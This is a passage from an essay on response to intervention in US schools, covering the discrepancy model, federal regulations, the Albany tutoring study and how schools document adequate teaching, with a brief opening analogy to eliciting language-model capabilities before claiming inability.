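# Response to Intervention: Ruling Out Poor Teaching Before Diagnosing a Learning Disability, and What It Implies for Testing Language Models

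## Learning disability, the IQ test and the rule about inadequate teaching

Response to intervention (RTI) is a method that American schools use to help children who fall behind in reading, writing or mathematics and, in many places, to decide which of those children have a learning disability. Teachers give a struggling child increasingly intensive teaching and measure progress often. If the child still makes too little progress, the school counts that as evidence of a disability. The method spread after Congress revised the main special-education law, the Individuals with Disabilities Education Act (IDEA), in 2004. Before that, many districts looked for a large gap between a child's IQ score and a score in reading or another school subject.

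A child may read badly because of a lasting difficulty, or because nobody properly taught the child to read, and a low score looks the same in both cases. Federal regulations therefore include the inadequate-instruction rule, which forbids a school to find a child disabled if lack of appropriate teaching is the determinant factor.

People who test language models (the text-generating programs behind chatbots) have a similar problem. A capability is something a model can do under at least some conditions that testers could realistically set up. Elicitation means the prompts, tools, budgets, settings and fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) that testers use to get a model to show what it can do. A claim of inability is a statement that a model cannot do something, not just that it failed a given test. The question is whether anyone should make such a claim before trying adequate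 elicitation and documenting the attempt.

### The legal category

Specific learning disability is one of the categories under which a child can qualify for special education in the United States. The U.S. Department of Education defines it as a disorder that affects at least one of the basic psychological processes people rely on to understand or use language, whether spoken or written. The disorder may show up as trouble with listening, thinking, speaking, reading, writing, spelling or calculating. The definition includes dyslexia as an example and excludes learning problems that come primarily from a visual, hearing or motor disability, intellectual disability, emotional disturbance, or environmental, cultural or economic disadvantage.

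The opening of this definition dates from 1968, and people have complained about it for nearly as long. The definition is fairly clear about what a learning disability is not. RTI Action Network's *Identifying Learning Disabilities in the Context of Response to Intervention*, an article that favours the newer method, cites a 1976 objection from the writer Ross that, without the exclusions, the definition describes a learning disability only as an inability to learn.

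Researchers and parents wanted to identify "unexpected" underachievement, meaning that a child struggles although none of the usual reasons applies. Calling a result unexpected requires some idea of what to expect, and most of the argument since then has been about where that expectation should come from. In 1977 the federal government based it on the child's intellectual ability, which in practice meant an IQ test.

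### The 1977 rule

Congress wrote the category of specific learning disability into law in 1975 without saying how to identify the children who belonged in it. *State Eligibility Requirements for Specific Learning Disabilities* (Ahearn, 2008) recounts that the statute instead required the Commissioner of Education to produce criteria. His office's draft included a mathematical formula. Most of the comments that raised concerns were about the formula, and the final regulations of December 29, 1977 left it out.

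The team evaluating a child still had to find that the child was not achieving in line with age and ability "when provided with learning experiences appropriate for the child's age and ability levels". It also had to find a severe discrepancy between achievement and intellectual ability in at least one of seven areas, such as basic reading skill or mathematics calculation.

So the rule mentioned teaching from the start, but this had little influence. According to the RTI Action Network article, the discrepancy was the only positive sign of learning disability in the 1977 regulations (everything else was a reason to rule a child out), and many districts came to use a set of test scores to decide which children could get special education. This is understandable, because a psychologist can produce two scores and subtract them, while judging whether the previous two years of reading lessons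 were any good is slow, and awkward for the school that gave them.

With no federal formula, states and districts chose their own thresholds. According to a review, *The Use of Cognitive Tests in the Assessment of Dyslexia*, evaluators typically ask for a gap of one to two standard deviations, or 15 to 30 points on the most common tests.

### Two children and a 20-point threshold

Publishers usually scale both IQ and achievement tests to an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Suppose a district requires a gap of 20 points between the two scores and tests two children, Ana and Ben. Ana has an IQ of 110 and a reading score of 88, so she qualifies with a gap of 22 points. Ben has an IQ of 90 and a reading score of 78, and his gap of 12 points is too small to qualify. Yet Ben reads worse than Ana. On a normal distribution, his reading score is at about the 7th percentile and hers is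 at about the 21st.

Part of this comes from a statistical mistake that Shepard described in 1980 in *An Evaluation of the Regression Discrepancy Method for Identifying Children*. Subtracting a child's achievement score from their IQ assumes that the two are perfectly correlated. The actual correlation is around .6, so achievement scores regress to the mean. Children with an IQ of 110 score about 106 on average in reading, and children with an IQ of 90 score about 94. Subtraction therefore overestimates the expected achievement of high-IQ children and underestimates that of low-IQ children, which makes children with higher IQs more likely to show a "severe" gap.

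The fix is to compare the child with other children of the same IQ. The Wisconsin Administrative Code's *Regression Formula for Calculating Significant Discrepancy Scores* (2004) contains one version. With r for the correlation between the tests, and a standard deviation of 15 on both, it comes to:

Expected achievement = r × (IQ − 100) + 100

Size of the gap = (expected achievement − actual achievement) ÷ (15 × √(1 − r²))

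The denominator is the standard error of estimate, which measures how widely the scores of children with the same IQ vary around their expected score. An earlier printing of the same appendix, in the Wisconsin Administrative Code (2000), gave .62 as the correlation to use when the real one was unknown, and set the cut-off at 1.75 standard errors to identify the bottom 4%. The results for Ana and Ben are as follows.

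| | Ana | Ben |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IQ | 110 | 90 |
| Reading score | 88 | 78 |
| Plain gap | 22 | 12 |
| Qualifies at 20 points | Yes | No |
| Expected reading score (r = .62) | 106.2 | 93.8 |
| Shortfall from expected score | 18.2 | 15.8 |
| Shortfall in standard errors | 1.55 | 1.34 |
| Qualifies at 1.75 standard errors | No | No |
| Qualifies at 1.5 standard errors | Yes | No |

The cut-off of 1.5 in the last row comes from the New Mexico Public Education Department's *Specific Learning Disability Severe Discrepancy Regression Table* (2018). Evaluators there also had to use a correlation of .7, .6 or .5, depending on which IQ test they had given. By the same arithmetic, Ana's shortfall is 1.77 standard errors at a correlation of .7 and 1.31 at .5. Whether she qualifies as having a disability therefore depends on her state and on which IQ test the psychologist gave her. Ben does not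 qualify in any of these cases.

The correction removes the bias toward high-IQ children, and Shepard thought it better than every other formula she examined. She still called the method seriously deficient as a sole criterion. The correction also leaves Ben further than Ana from getting help with reading, though he needs it more.

### The case against the gap

One complaint about the discrepancy model was that students often waited a long time for services. *The Response-to-Intervention Approach (RTI)*, a teacher training unit from the IRIS Center at Vanderbilt University, begins with a school team that has learned of this problem. The usual explanation is that most first graders read only a little, so even a child in real trouble cannot yet score far below the rest. The gap grows over the following years, while the child goes without help.

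Shepard's paper gives some support for this. Scores expressed as grade levels spread out as children get older, so a fixed rule such as "one year behind" identifies more children in higher grades even though their ability to learn hasn't really changed. Her point is about formulas built on grade levels, however. Standard scores like Ana's and Ben's adjust for the spread, so for them the case for a delay rests more on the first-grade explanation than on a count of children who waited.

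Another objection is that scores near the threshold are unstable. Fletcher, Francis and colleagues (2005), in *Evidence-Based Assessment of Learning Disabilities in Children and Adolescents*, point out that reading and mathematics skills follow a normal distribution, with no natural break between disabled and non-disabled children. Any cutoff therefore separates children with similar scores, and measurement error moves some of them across it each time they take a test. The review cites an analysis of real and simulated data by Francis and others, in which up to 35% of cases shifted across a cutoff based on a single test. Similar problems arise when the rule uses the difference between two test scores.

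The tests that Shepard discussed were very reliable, at about .92 for ability and .98 for achievement, but the difference between two scores still has a standard error of nearly 5 points. Ana's difference exceeds the threshold by only 2 points, so measurement error alone could have put her over it. Testing her several times would help. Shepard proposed four occasions, but Fletcher and colleagues estimate that this would take 10 to 12 hours per child and use money that could pay for teaching.

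The errors are worse because learning disabilities are rare. In one of Shepard's hypothetical examples, 5 children in 100 have a learning disability and an imperfect test flags 5 in 100. She sets the ratio of errors to correct identifications at three to one, so the test finds 2 of the disabled children, misses 3 and wrongly flags 3 others. Loosening the cut-off to flag 10 in 100 leaves the ratio unchanged, because the test then finds 3 of the 5, misses 2 and wrongly flags 7 others. Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and only a more valid test reduces both.

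The objection that did the most damage concerns what the gap is supposed to identify. In my reading of the evidence, an outsider would say the damage was deserved.

If poor readers with a gap between IQ and reading achievement are a distinct kind of child, they should differ from other poor readers in something besides the gap itself. Fletcher and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, by Hoskyn and Swanson in 2000 and by Stuebing and others in 2002, which compared the two groups on measures of achievement and cognition and found negligible to small differences. Fletcher co-authored the 2002 analysis, but Hoskyn and Swanson worked separately and reached much the same result. Other studies in the review found no difference in long-term prognosis or in response to teaching. The distinction was no better supported when another measure, such as listening comprehension, replaced IQ.

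*A Misuse of IQ Scores* describes considerable overlap between the groups on most of the abilities that researchers measured, especially those closest to reading. *Differentiating between difficult-to-remediate and readily remediated poor readers* (2000) discusses a study in which IQ did not distinguish the poor readers who caught up readily after extra help from those who did not. If these findings are right, a school has no educational reason to help Ana and turn Ben away.

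Shepard raised another problem, which leads directly to the present law. A long absence from school, or a curriculum that neglects basic skills, can produce a gap between IQ and achievement in a child with no disability. Such a child needs more teaching, but not the kind designed for a learning disability. Even after carefully correcting for regression, a psychologist cannot tell from two scores taken at one point in time how the child fell behind.

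### The defenders' reply

The best defence of the gap is that a learning disability is supposed to be unexpected. If a school drops the comparison with ability and looks only at low reading scores, "learning disability" becomes another name for poor reading. *The Use of Cognitive Tests in the Assessment of Dyslexia* criticises the procedure but grants that it addresses unexpectedness directly and in a standardised way, and that the same testing can help to diagnose or exclude other disorders. More recently, Wagner, Zirps and colleagues have described samples of poor readers as a mixture of people who read about as well as their language and other school work would predict and people with dyslexia, who read worse than that. Averages over such a mixture could hide a real difference.

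The critics concede part of this. Fletcher and colleagues agree that low achievement alone does not capture the idea of unexpected underachievement.

Defenders also have some data. *Test of the definition of learning disability* (2005) diagnosed 312 children, 66% of its sample, by the difference between IQ and achievement. It reported no overidentification, on the grounds that every child had at least one achievement score below 100. That is a weak check, since about half of all children score below 100 on any one test. Only 7% of the children qualified because of a score in the 90s. Their mean IQ was 123, and both teachers and parents reported learning problems. A rule based only on low scores would exclude these children, and it is not obvious that it should.

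The argument from instability applies to RTI as well, because RTI also relies on a cut-off, in this case for "inadequate response to teaching". The RTI Action Network article supports RTI but accepts that fixed cut points for response are no better than fixed discrepancy scores.

The defenders are right that the category needs some standard for how well a child should be expected to learn. But IQ has worked badly as that standard because it does little to predict which poor readers will improve with help. RTI instead bases the expectation on how other children respond to teaching, so a child's failure to learn is unexpected if most other children learn from the same instruction.

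### The 2004 law and its regulations

Congress changed the statute in 2004. The Department of Education published the detailed regulations on August 14, 2006, and they took effect on October 13 of that year, according to LD OnLine.

Section 300.307 is about the criteria that each state adopts. Under the text of the U.S. Department of Education, a state:

- cannot make a severe gap between ability and achievement a condition for finding a specific learning disability;
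- has to let schools use a process that looks at how the child responds to "scientific, research-based intervention";
- is free to allow other procedures that rest on research.

The wording in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Specific learning disabilities* was the same in June 2026. A state may forbid the use of the discrepancy or leave it optional, as the Department explained in a letter that Ahearn quotes. It is therefore wrong to describe the change as the abolition of the IQ test, as people sometimes do. In Ahearn's 2008 survey, 36 of the 42 states that had revised their rules still allowed the discrepancy, and the other six required RTI and ruled the discrepancy out.

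The inadequate-instruction rule is in section 300.306, *Determination of eligibility*, of the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online text of federal regulations. A school must not determine that a child has a disability if the determinant factor is lack of appropriate instruction in reading or mathematics, or limited English proficiency. The rule applies to every disability category, whatever method the school uses. Because the factor must be "determinant", a badly taught child can still be found to have a disability, but the section contains no test for deciding whether poor teaching or a disability explains a low score.

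Under section 300.309 (eCFR, *Determining the existence of a specific learning disability*), the team, which includes the parents, may find that a child has a specific learning disability only if three conditions are met. First, the child does not achieve adequately for age or grade in at least one of eight areas when provided with appropriate instruction. Second, the child either makes too little progress in a process based on response to intervention or shows a relevant pattern of strengths and weaknesses. Third, the difficulty is not primarily the result of another cause, such as a hearing disability, emotional disturbance, economic disadvantage or limited English. The pattern of strengths and weaknesses may be relative to "intellectual development", so the law still allows teams to use ability test scores.

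Under the same section, the team must consider data showing that qualified personnel gave the child appropriate instruction in regular education settings, before the referral or as part of it. The team must also consider documentation of repeated assessments at reasonable intervals, which the school must have provided to the parents. The section does not specify how good the teaching must have been or how many assessments are enough. It also mentions only reading and mathematics, although the eight areas include oral expression and listening comprehension.

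The RTI Action Network article describes this duty as perhaps the most significant change. Earlier versions of the law had already listed poor teaching among the things to rule out. Since 2004, a team has had to look at evidence about the teaching in every case, even when the district still uses the discrepancy.

Response to intervention is not enough for a diagnosis either, because the regulations forbid schools to use any one measure as the sole criterion. After a 2001 conference, the Department convened a group of researchers, who had recommended the same combination that the article supports: low achievement, insufficient response to effective teaching, and a check for other explanations.

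### The three tiers

Schools organise RTI in levels. The common arrangement, as the IRIS Center describes it, begins with universal screening, a short test given to every child to identify those at risk of falling behind.

- **Tier 1** is ordinary classroom teaching, using methods that research has shown to work. Teachers check progress weekly.
- **Tier 2** is added help for children whose progress is too slow, usually in a small group, from the classroom teacher or another professional. The frequent checks continue.
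- **Tier 3** is the most intensive help, for children who still make too little progress after Tier 2.

After Tier 3, a child in some places may qualify for special education based on the progress data, while in others the school first carries out a shorter or a full evaluation. Parents can ask for an evaluation before the child has gone through all the tiers.

The arrangement fits section 300.309 closely. A school that teaches through the tiers and keeps proper records will already have the two things the team must consider: an account of the instruction the child received and a series of dated measurements taken during that instruction. A district that relies on the IQ gap has to collect both separately.

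## Why teaching was made part of the diagnosis

The 2004 law let schools use a child's response to teaching as evidence when diagnosing a learning disability. Much of the argument for this goes back to Marie Clay, a New Zealand researcher who developed Reading Recovery, a one-to-one tutoring programme for young children who fall behind in reading. In a 1987 article, "Learning to be Learning Disabled", she objected that researchers looking for the causes of reading disability had not controlled for the children's educational history.

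Her reasoning went roughly like this. One child has no disorder but misses a lot of school through illness, picks up wrong ideas about how reading works and keeps falling further behind. Another has a mild brain dysfunction and does not learn from the lessons. Both practise bad habits every day, and by the age of ten they have done so for about five years. Their results on tests of spelling, naming letters or remembering a list of words therefore reflect those years as well as whatever they were born with. A researcher who finds that poor readers do badly on such tests cannot tell whether the weakness caused the poor reading or came from it.

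### Teaching as a test

Poor teaching and a lasting difficulty with the sounds of language can produce the same low reading score. If the teaching improves, a child who lacked only good lessons should catch up fairly quickly, while a child with the lasting difficulty should gain less. So the school teaches the child well for some months and measures reading before and after.

A version of this idea appears in the first published case of a developmental reading disorder, W. Pringle Morgan's 1896 account of a 14-year-old called Percy, which Adlof and Hogan (2018) retell in *Understanding Dyslexia in the Context of Developmental Language Disorders*. Morgan noted that Percy had been at school or with tutors since he was seven, and that they had made every effort to teach him, but he could still hardly spell out words of one syllable. Morgan had to trust that this teaching was good, whereas Clay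 wanted researchers to do the teaching themselves.

How much a failure to catch up should change anyone's mind depends on two rates. Take 100 poor readers in first grade, and suppose that 20 have a lasting difficulty and 80 only need better lessons. (These numbers are invented.) Suppose also that a semester of good tutoring brings 80% of the badly taught children up to average, and 25% of the children with a lasting difficulty. Afterwards 16 badly taught children and 15 children with a lasting difficulty are still behind. A child who is still behind now has a 48% chance of having a lasting difficulty, up from 20%. In terms of odds:

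Odds after teaching = odds before × (share still behind among children with a lasting difficulty ÷ share still behind among badly taught children)

Here that is 20/80 × (0.75 ÷ 0.20), or about 0.94.

Weak tutoring makes the test much less informative. If it brought only 30% of the badly taught children up to average, and 10% of the others, then 56 and 18 would still be behind. The chance that a child still behind had a lasting difficulty would be 24%, only slightly higher than before the tutoring. The value of the result therefore depends on fidelity, the degree to which teachers carry out the teaching as designed. A second semester of the good tutoring would raise the chance from 48% to about 78% for children who were still behind, but only if its effect on each child were independent of the first semester's. It probably wouldn't be, because whatever kept a badly taught child from catching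 up the first time, such as missing half the sessions, is likely to happen again.

### The Albany study

*Cognitive Profiles of Difficult-to-Remediate and Readily Remediated Poor Readers* (Vellutino, Scanlon and colleagues, 1996) started from Clay's objection. The researchers began with 1,407 kindergartners from 17 schools in six districts around Albany, New York, and gave them about two hours of tests of language, memory, vision, attention and early literacy. Testing this early matters because a five-year-old's reading trouble has had little time to cause other weaknesses.

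In November of first grade, teachers rated 1,284 of these children on a five-point scale, and about 15% got the lowest rating in reading. To enter the study as a poor reader, a child with that rating also had to meet these conditions:

- a score at or below the 15th percentile in either reading printed words aloud or sounding out nonsense words;
- an IQ of at least 90 on either the verbal or the non-verbal scale;
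- no severe vision, hearing or emotional problem, frequent ear infections, limited intellectual ability, daily medication, neurological disorder or English as a second language.

Of the 1,284 children, 118 (about 9%) qualified. By the usual criteria of the time, they had a specific reading disability. The researchers also picked 65 normal readers from the same classrooms for comparison.

The researchers randomly assigned 76 of the poor readers to one-to-one tutoring for 30 minutes a day, while the other 42 received whatever help their schools offered. Most of the tutored children had 70 to 80 sessions in the first semester, or 35 to 40 hours. The children spent about half of each session reading connected text. The tutor divided the rest, according to the child's needs, between hearing the separate sounds in words, linking letters to sounds, learning common words by sight, and writing. All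 14 tutors were certified teachers and took a 30-hour seminar before they began. They taped every session, and the programme's designers reviewed one in ten of the tapes and discussed them with the tutor.

At the end of first grade the children took the two reading tests again. Combining them into one score gave these results:

| Percentile after one semester | Daily tutoring (76 children) | Some tutoring by the school (16) | Small groups at school (26) |
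| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15th or below | 12 (16%) | 4 (25%) | 7 (27%) |
| 16th to 30th | 13 (17%) | 1 (6%) | 5 (19%) |
| 31st to 45th | 17 (22%) | 4 (25%) | 9 (35%) |
| Above 45th | 34 (45%) | 7 (44%) | 5 (19%) |

Vellutino and colleagues counted any score above the 30th percentile as average reading. By that standard, 67% of the tutored children had become average readers in one semester, and the researchers concluded that most of them had never been disabled in the usual sense.

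Tutoring had a smaller advantage over the schools' own help. Over half of the children in small groups also passed the 30th percentile. The difference between them and the tutored children was not statistically significant at that cutoff, but it was at the 45th percentile. Some school reading teachers had copied the project's programme, which probably narrowed the gap.

Every poor reader got some kind of help, so the study cannot show how many would have caught up without it. Some would have, because the researchers picked the children for low scores, and low scores tend to rise on a retest even without help. Many of the children also needed less improvement to catch up than the entry rule suggests, because one low score out of two was enough to qualify. The quarter who later improved fastest averaged about the 22nd percentile on the combined score before tutoring began, and a few were probably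 above the 30th. These effects are unlikely to explain the whole improvement, because between winter and spring the tutored children's scores on the word-reading test rose by about 22 words on average, against about 10 for the normal readers.

### Who was hard to teach

If the children who stayed behind had a lasting difficulty, they should also have differed from the others in some ability that reading depends on. Vellutino and colleagues fitted a straight line to each tutored child's reading scores from kindergarten to the autumn of second grade, ranked the 74 children who remained by slope, and divided them into four groups. The slowest and fastest groups had similar average IQs, 101 and 106. The table below gives their averages on some of the other tests, in standard deviations from normal readers of average IQ. A minus sign means worse.

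| Test | Slowest group | Fastest group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Naming letters, kindergarten | −2.9 | −1.5 |
| Separating the sounds in words, end of first grade | −1.4 | −0.6 |
| Speed of naming letters, first grade | −1.4 | 0.0 |
| Putting a scrambled spoken sentence in order | −2.2 | −1.0 |
| Defining words | −0.5 | 0.0 |
| Copying patterns with blocks | +0.1 | +0.2 |

The two groups differed significantly on the first four tests, which mostly depend on phonological skill, meaning the ability to store, retrieve and manipulate the sounds of words. They differed little, and not significantly, on the last two, which tested vision and word meaning. Earlier research had found the same pattern between poor and normal readers. The Albany study found it among poor readers who had all had the same good tutoring, which is a large part of what Clay had asked for.

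But it does not fully answer her. Most of the differences come from tests in first grade, during or after the tutoring, when the faster group had already learned more about letters and sounds. In kindergarten, the slowest and fastest groups did not differ significantly in separating the sounds in words. They did differ in naming letters, but parents and preschools teach letter names, so experience could explain this. The researchers reply that the poor readers had not lacked exposure to print, because they had done about as well as normal readers on kindergarten tests of what print is for. But one item on those tests asked the best way to find out what is in a can, and knowing to read the label is weak evidence that a child has been taught the alphabet.

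The pattern also has exceptions. The second-slowest group did at least as well as the two faster groups at separating sounds in first grade, so something other than trouble separating sounds must have held some of those children back. The fastest group was also about as far below normal readers (1.65 standard deviations) as the slowest group (1.70) at repeating strings of digits from memory.

The researchers explain this by proposing that reading ability and the skills behind it lie on a continuum. A child with strong phonological skills can learn to read from mediocre lessons, and a child with weak ones may struggle even with excellent lessons. If that is right, the odds calculation above simplifies matters by dividing children into those who were badly taught and those with a lasting difficulty. Good teaching also helped both kinds of children. Even the slowest group learned to read more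 new words between winter and spring than the normal readers did (17 against 10), but it gained slightly less in sounding out nonsense words.

### How many children are still behind

Vellutino and colleagues also estimated what share of all first graders would still read poorly after tutoring. The 76 tutored children were 64% of the 118 poor readers, so the researchers treated this group as representing 64% of the 1,284 first graders, or 827 children. The 12 who were still at or below the 15th percentile were 1.5% of that number, and the 25 at or below the 30th were 3%. Without the tutoring, about 9% of children in the same schools would have met the criteria for a reading disability.

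The 1.5% figure changes considerably with the criterion, though people sometimes treat it as an estimate of how common real reading disability is. The last two rows below repeat the calculation with other possible cutoffs.

| Criterion for "still behind" | Tutored children | Share of all first graders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15th percentile or below | 12 of 76 | 1.5% |
| 30th percentile or below | 25 of 76 | 3.0% |
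| 45th percentile or below | 42 of 76 | 5.1% |
| Growth in the slower half of the tutored group | 37 of 74 | 4.6% |

RTI Action Network's *Making Decisions About Adequate Progress in Tier 2* lists splitting the group at the median, with this study as the source, among the methods for identifying children who do not respond. The method may seem odd, because it puts about half the children in the slower half however good the teaching is. The lists of criteria in use also differ in other ways, which matters when schools have to choose one.

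The results also depend on when the children were tested. The slowest group had risen to the 20th percentile on average by the end of first grade, but by autumn it was back to the 5th. The next group fell from the 29th to the 17th. Judging by those averages, about half of the tutored children were below the 30th percentile after the summer, compared with the headline figure of a third. Children below the 40th percentile in the autumn then got another 8 to 10 weeks of tutoring, and by the following spring the two groups averaged the 14th and 28th percentiles.

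The 1.5% figure understates the share of all children who still read very badly after good teaching. The study excluded children with an IQ below 90 on both scales, however badly they read, and children still learning English, but the researchers counted both groups in the population they divided by. The schools were also in middle-class and upper-middle-class districts, so the study doesn't show how much higher the share would be in a poor district, where more children may arrive with little experience of books or with weak vocabularies.

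A 2008 follow-up by Vellutino, Scanlon and two others started earlier and found a larger figure. They chose kindergartners at or below the 30th percentile in naming letters and gave a random half of them small-group lessons twice a week for a year. Children still at risk at the start of first grade could then get daily one-to-one tutoring. Of the 117 children who had the project's help, 98 (84%) became at least average readers, 72 of them with only the kindergarten lessons. The other 19 did not, despite both years of help. If about 30% of all children fall below the entry line, as in the group the publisher used to set the test's percentiles, those 19 represent roughly 5% of all children.

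At the end of first grade, those 19 scored in the low-average to average range, and a school that tested them then would have concluded that they had responded. By the end of second grade, they were below average.

Reviews give a much wider range. Al Otaiba and Fuchs compared 23 studies in 2002 and found that between 8% and 80% of children did not respond to the reading help they received. These are percentages of the children in treatment, so one would expect them to be larger than percentages of a whole school. But a tenfold spread means that the figure depends heavily on which children the researchers included, what they taught and where they set the cutoff for a response. *Individual differences in response to early interventions in reading* (Torgesen, 2000) reviews five prevention studies against the goal that every child should learn to read adequately, and calls the children who don't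 "treatment resisters" and a lingering problem.

*Avoiding the Devastating Downward Spiral*, an article from the American Federation of Teachers union, was more hopeful. It cited a national assessment in which 37% of fourth graders had "below basic" reading skills and claimed that schools now had the knowledge to reduce this to a single digit. That figure is an imprecise target. The studies agree that early teaching removes a large part of the apparent disability, but they disagree on how much remains, so none of these percentages should be treated as fixed.

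### What a failure to respond leaves open

Adlof and Hogan trace the 2004 change in the law to the Albany study and others like it. The Albany study's central finding was that most children in these districts who met the usual criteria for a reading disability could read at an average level after one semester of good teaching. This supports the inadequate-instruction rule well, but it offers less support for inferring that a child who does not catch up has a disability. Clay didn't make that inference. She expected the small group left over after Reading Recovery to still include both children whose trouble came from events in their lives and children whose trouble was organic.

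Poor teaching is a much less likely explanation for a child's reading difficulties after 35 hours of careful individual tutoring, but the child may have needed more tutoring or a different kind. In *Intensive Remedial Instruction for Children with Severe Reading Disabilities*, Torgesen, Alexander and colleagues gave 67.5 hours of one-to-one teaching in eight weeks to 60 children who already had severe reading disabilities. The children made very large gains that lasted for the two years of follow-up.

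Older children can improve too. What Works Clearinghouse's *Effects of intensive reading remediation for second and third graders* (2023), a federal review of a 2004 study by Blachman and others, reports a statistically significant gain in word reading among poor readers tutored individually for 50 minutes every school day from September to June. The reviewers had reservations about the design, which compared 37 tutored children with 32 others, most of whom were getting remedial lessons at school. Still, a child who has not responded to 15 weeks in first grade may well respond to a full school year in third.

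Absence or poor attention could also explain a low reading score. A child who attends half the sessions gets half the teaching, but the final score doesn't show this. The Albany researchers had excluded children who had severe emotional problems or took daily medication, and in their sample, tests of attention and planning did little to separate slow learners from fast ones. An ordinary school cannot exclude anyone, so it has to check each child for these other possible causes.

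Language problems are perhaps the most important of the other explanations, because the Albany sample was unlikely to reveal them. Children with developmental language disorder have lasting trouble with spoken language, including vocabulary and grammar, that no other condition explains. Adlof and Hogan cite a pooled analysis in which 55% of children with dyslexia also met the criteria for this disorder, and several studies in which children with these broader problems responded less well to teaching than children whose trouble was only phonological. A few months of work on letters and sounds would do little for a weak vocabulary. The school would record the child as a non-responder and might never find out that it had treated only part of the problem.

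Measurement error also remains, as it did for the IQ gap, although repeated tests during teaching reduce it.

Peter Johnston, who writes about literacy teaching, draws a stronger conclusion from this sort of list. In his view, a child's failure to learn is mainly evidence that the teaching is not yet right for that child. This is a good rule for day-to-day teaching, but it goes too far as a rule for diagnosis. No amount of teaching could then show that a child has a lasting difficulty, and a school could go on adjusting lessons for years while the child waited for an evaluation.

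The Albany results are some reason to draw a conclusion sooner. The four groups kept their order through the end of second grade, although the slower children had extra tutoring. In Vellutino's later reanalysis, the children's first-semester gains and summer losses together explained about 35% of the differences in their basic reading scores in second, third and fourth grade, after he controlled for IQ and starting level. IQ alone explained almost none.

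## Showing that the teaching was adequate

The Albany researchers could describe the teaching behind their results in some detail. When a school reports that a child did not improve after a semester of extra help, it is drawing the same kind of conclusion, usually with much less information about the help. Because the federal regulations don't specify how good the teaching must have been, the school has to set its own standard and defend it if a parent objects.

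A reasonable standard would cover the ordinary classroom lessons, the choice of intervention, the dose (the minutes and weeks of help, and the size of the group) and fidelity (how closely the teaching followed the intervention's design). A shortcoming in any of these could explain why a child is still behind.

Much of the evidence on how American schools manage this comes from *Evaluation of Response to Intervention Practices for Elementary School Reading*, which Balu, Zhu and colleagues (2015) carried out for the Department of Education in the 2011–12 school year. They studied 146 elementary schools, in 13 states, that had used RTI in reading for at least three years, and surveyed 1,105 other schools in the same states for comparison. Their best-known finding is that extra help seemed to slow some first graders' progress, but they also asked the staff who gave the help what they were doing,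 and the answers are at least as useful here.

### When much of the class is behind

*Spotlight on Research* (California State University Center for Closing the Opportunity Gap, 2020) describes RTI as looking at the instruction, the curriculum and the classroom before looking for a fault in the child. The easiest way to start is to count how many of the child's classmates are behind too.

Suppose a school flags children who score below the 25th percentile nationally. In a class of 24, it should expect to flag about 6. A class drawn at random from the whole country would have 14 or more flagged children only about once in 2,000 times. But real classes aren't drawn at random, and the children may come from a poor neighbourhood or have had a bad year in kindergarten. A test in September measures what happened before their current teacher met them.

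It is fairer to compare the class's gains between September and January with those of similar classes nearby. If most of the 14 gain little while similar children in those classes gain a lot, the classroom lessons are the most likely cause. Sending the 14 to small groups would not fix those lessons, and a child who made no progress in a group would still be spending most of the day in weak lessons.

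Many of the experienced schools in the federal evaluation flagged a lot of children. In the fall they placed 25% of their first graders in Tier 2 and 16% in Tier 3. Jack Fletcher, who led the 2005 review of assessment methods, took this as a sign that either the core reading programme was weak or the threshold for flagging children was wrong (Fletcher 2015, *Evaluation of RTI Practices for Elementary School Reading*, his commentary on the evaluation).

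The evaluators' data suggest that high cut scores are a likelier explanation than poor teaching for the number of children who fell below them. Thirty of the schools used the same first-grade screening test, in which children sound out nonsense words. Their cut scores ranged from 17 to 40, or from the 39th to the 63rd percentile nationally, so some schools were giving extra help to children who were better than average at the task. The schools in the evaluation also did slightly better than their states' averages in third-grade reading. A high count of children below a cut score is evidence about the teaching only if the cut score is sensible.

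### An intervention that has worked for this skill and age

*Response to Proven Intervention (RTPI)* (2021) argues that schools using Response to Intervention should choose their interventions much more carefully. It proposes counting a programme as proven only if it meets one of the top two evidence levels in the Every Student Succeeds Act, the main federal school law since 2015. Roughly, this means that a good randomised experiment, or a good study with a comparison group, found a significant benefit.

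That is a sensible minimum, but a school also has to ask what the benefit was and who got it. Evidence that a programme helped six-year-olds to sound out words is no evidence that it would help a nine-year-old who reads accurately but doesn't know what many of the words mean. So before the help begins, the school needs a record of what the child cannot do, such as the results of a short test of letter sounds or vocabulary, and a reason to think the programme teaches those skills.

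Even good evidence is patchier than the word "proven" suggests. Balu and colleagues collected 27 studies, published since 1999, of early reading interventions that schools might use within RTI. The ones that taught first graders in small groups produced 22 statistically significant benefits and 35 results that were not significant. Only 5 of the 27 tested reading as a whole, and 4 of those found a benefit. None of the 27 found a significant harm. Two thirds of the studies had 100 children or fewer, so they could easily have missed a modest benefit. (The full report and its own executive summary contradict each other on whether the evidence is stronger for first grade or for the two grades above it.)

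In all of these studies, researchers designed the intervention and controlled how staff delivered it. A school that designs its own intervention may be doing excellent work, but it has little basis for saying how many children should respond, so a child's failure to respond is hard to interpret.

### Enough help

The National Center on Improving Literacy's *Evidence-Based Reading Support in the Primary Grades* summarises the federal practice guide on RTI. According to Balu and colleagues, the guide suggests that children who struggle meet in small groups three to five times a week for about 20 to 40 minutes, which is 60 to 200 minutes a week. The interventions in the 27 studies lasted from 7 to 26 weeks. A school that stayed within both ranges could give a child anywhere from 7 to 87 hours of help, and it would be strange to treat a lack of progress after 7 hours the same as a lack of progress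 after 87.

In the experienced schools that offered intervention only to children below grade level, first-grade groups averaged 4.3 children and met for an average of 167 minutes a week. The Albany children had 150 minutes a week of one-to-one tutoring. If the adult leading a group divides her attention evenly, each child gets about 39 minutes of it a week. This estimate is crude, because children also learn from hearing each other read, but it shows why a record of minutes doesn't mean much without the group size.

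A record of intervention minutes also leaves out what the child missed. Teachers in the evaluation set aside about 97 minutes a day, or 485 a week, for the core reading lessons that everyone attends. A child who gets 160 minutes of intervention on top of these has 645 minutes a week, while a child who leaves core lessons to attend the intervention still has 485. The school's paperwork would show 160 minutes of Tier 2 for both.

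Of the 131 schools that answered the question for first grade, 88 (67%) gave at least some of the intervention during core reading time. Forty-five percent gave intervention to at least one group at every reading level, including children at or above grade level. Only about a fifth of schools gave the help outside core lessons and only to children who were behind, as most earlier trials had done. Timetables probably explain much of this, since an extra half hour of reading has to replace something else in the school day. In one earlier trial that the evaluators describe, some children were tutored during core lessons even though the researchers had specified otherwise and were monitoring the schools.

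### Measuring whether the lessons happened as designed

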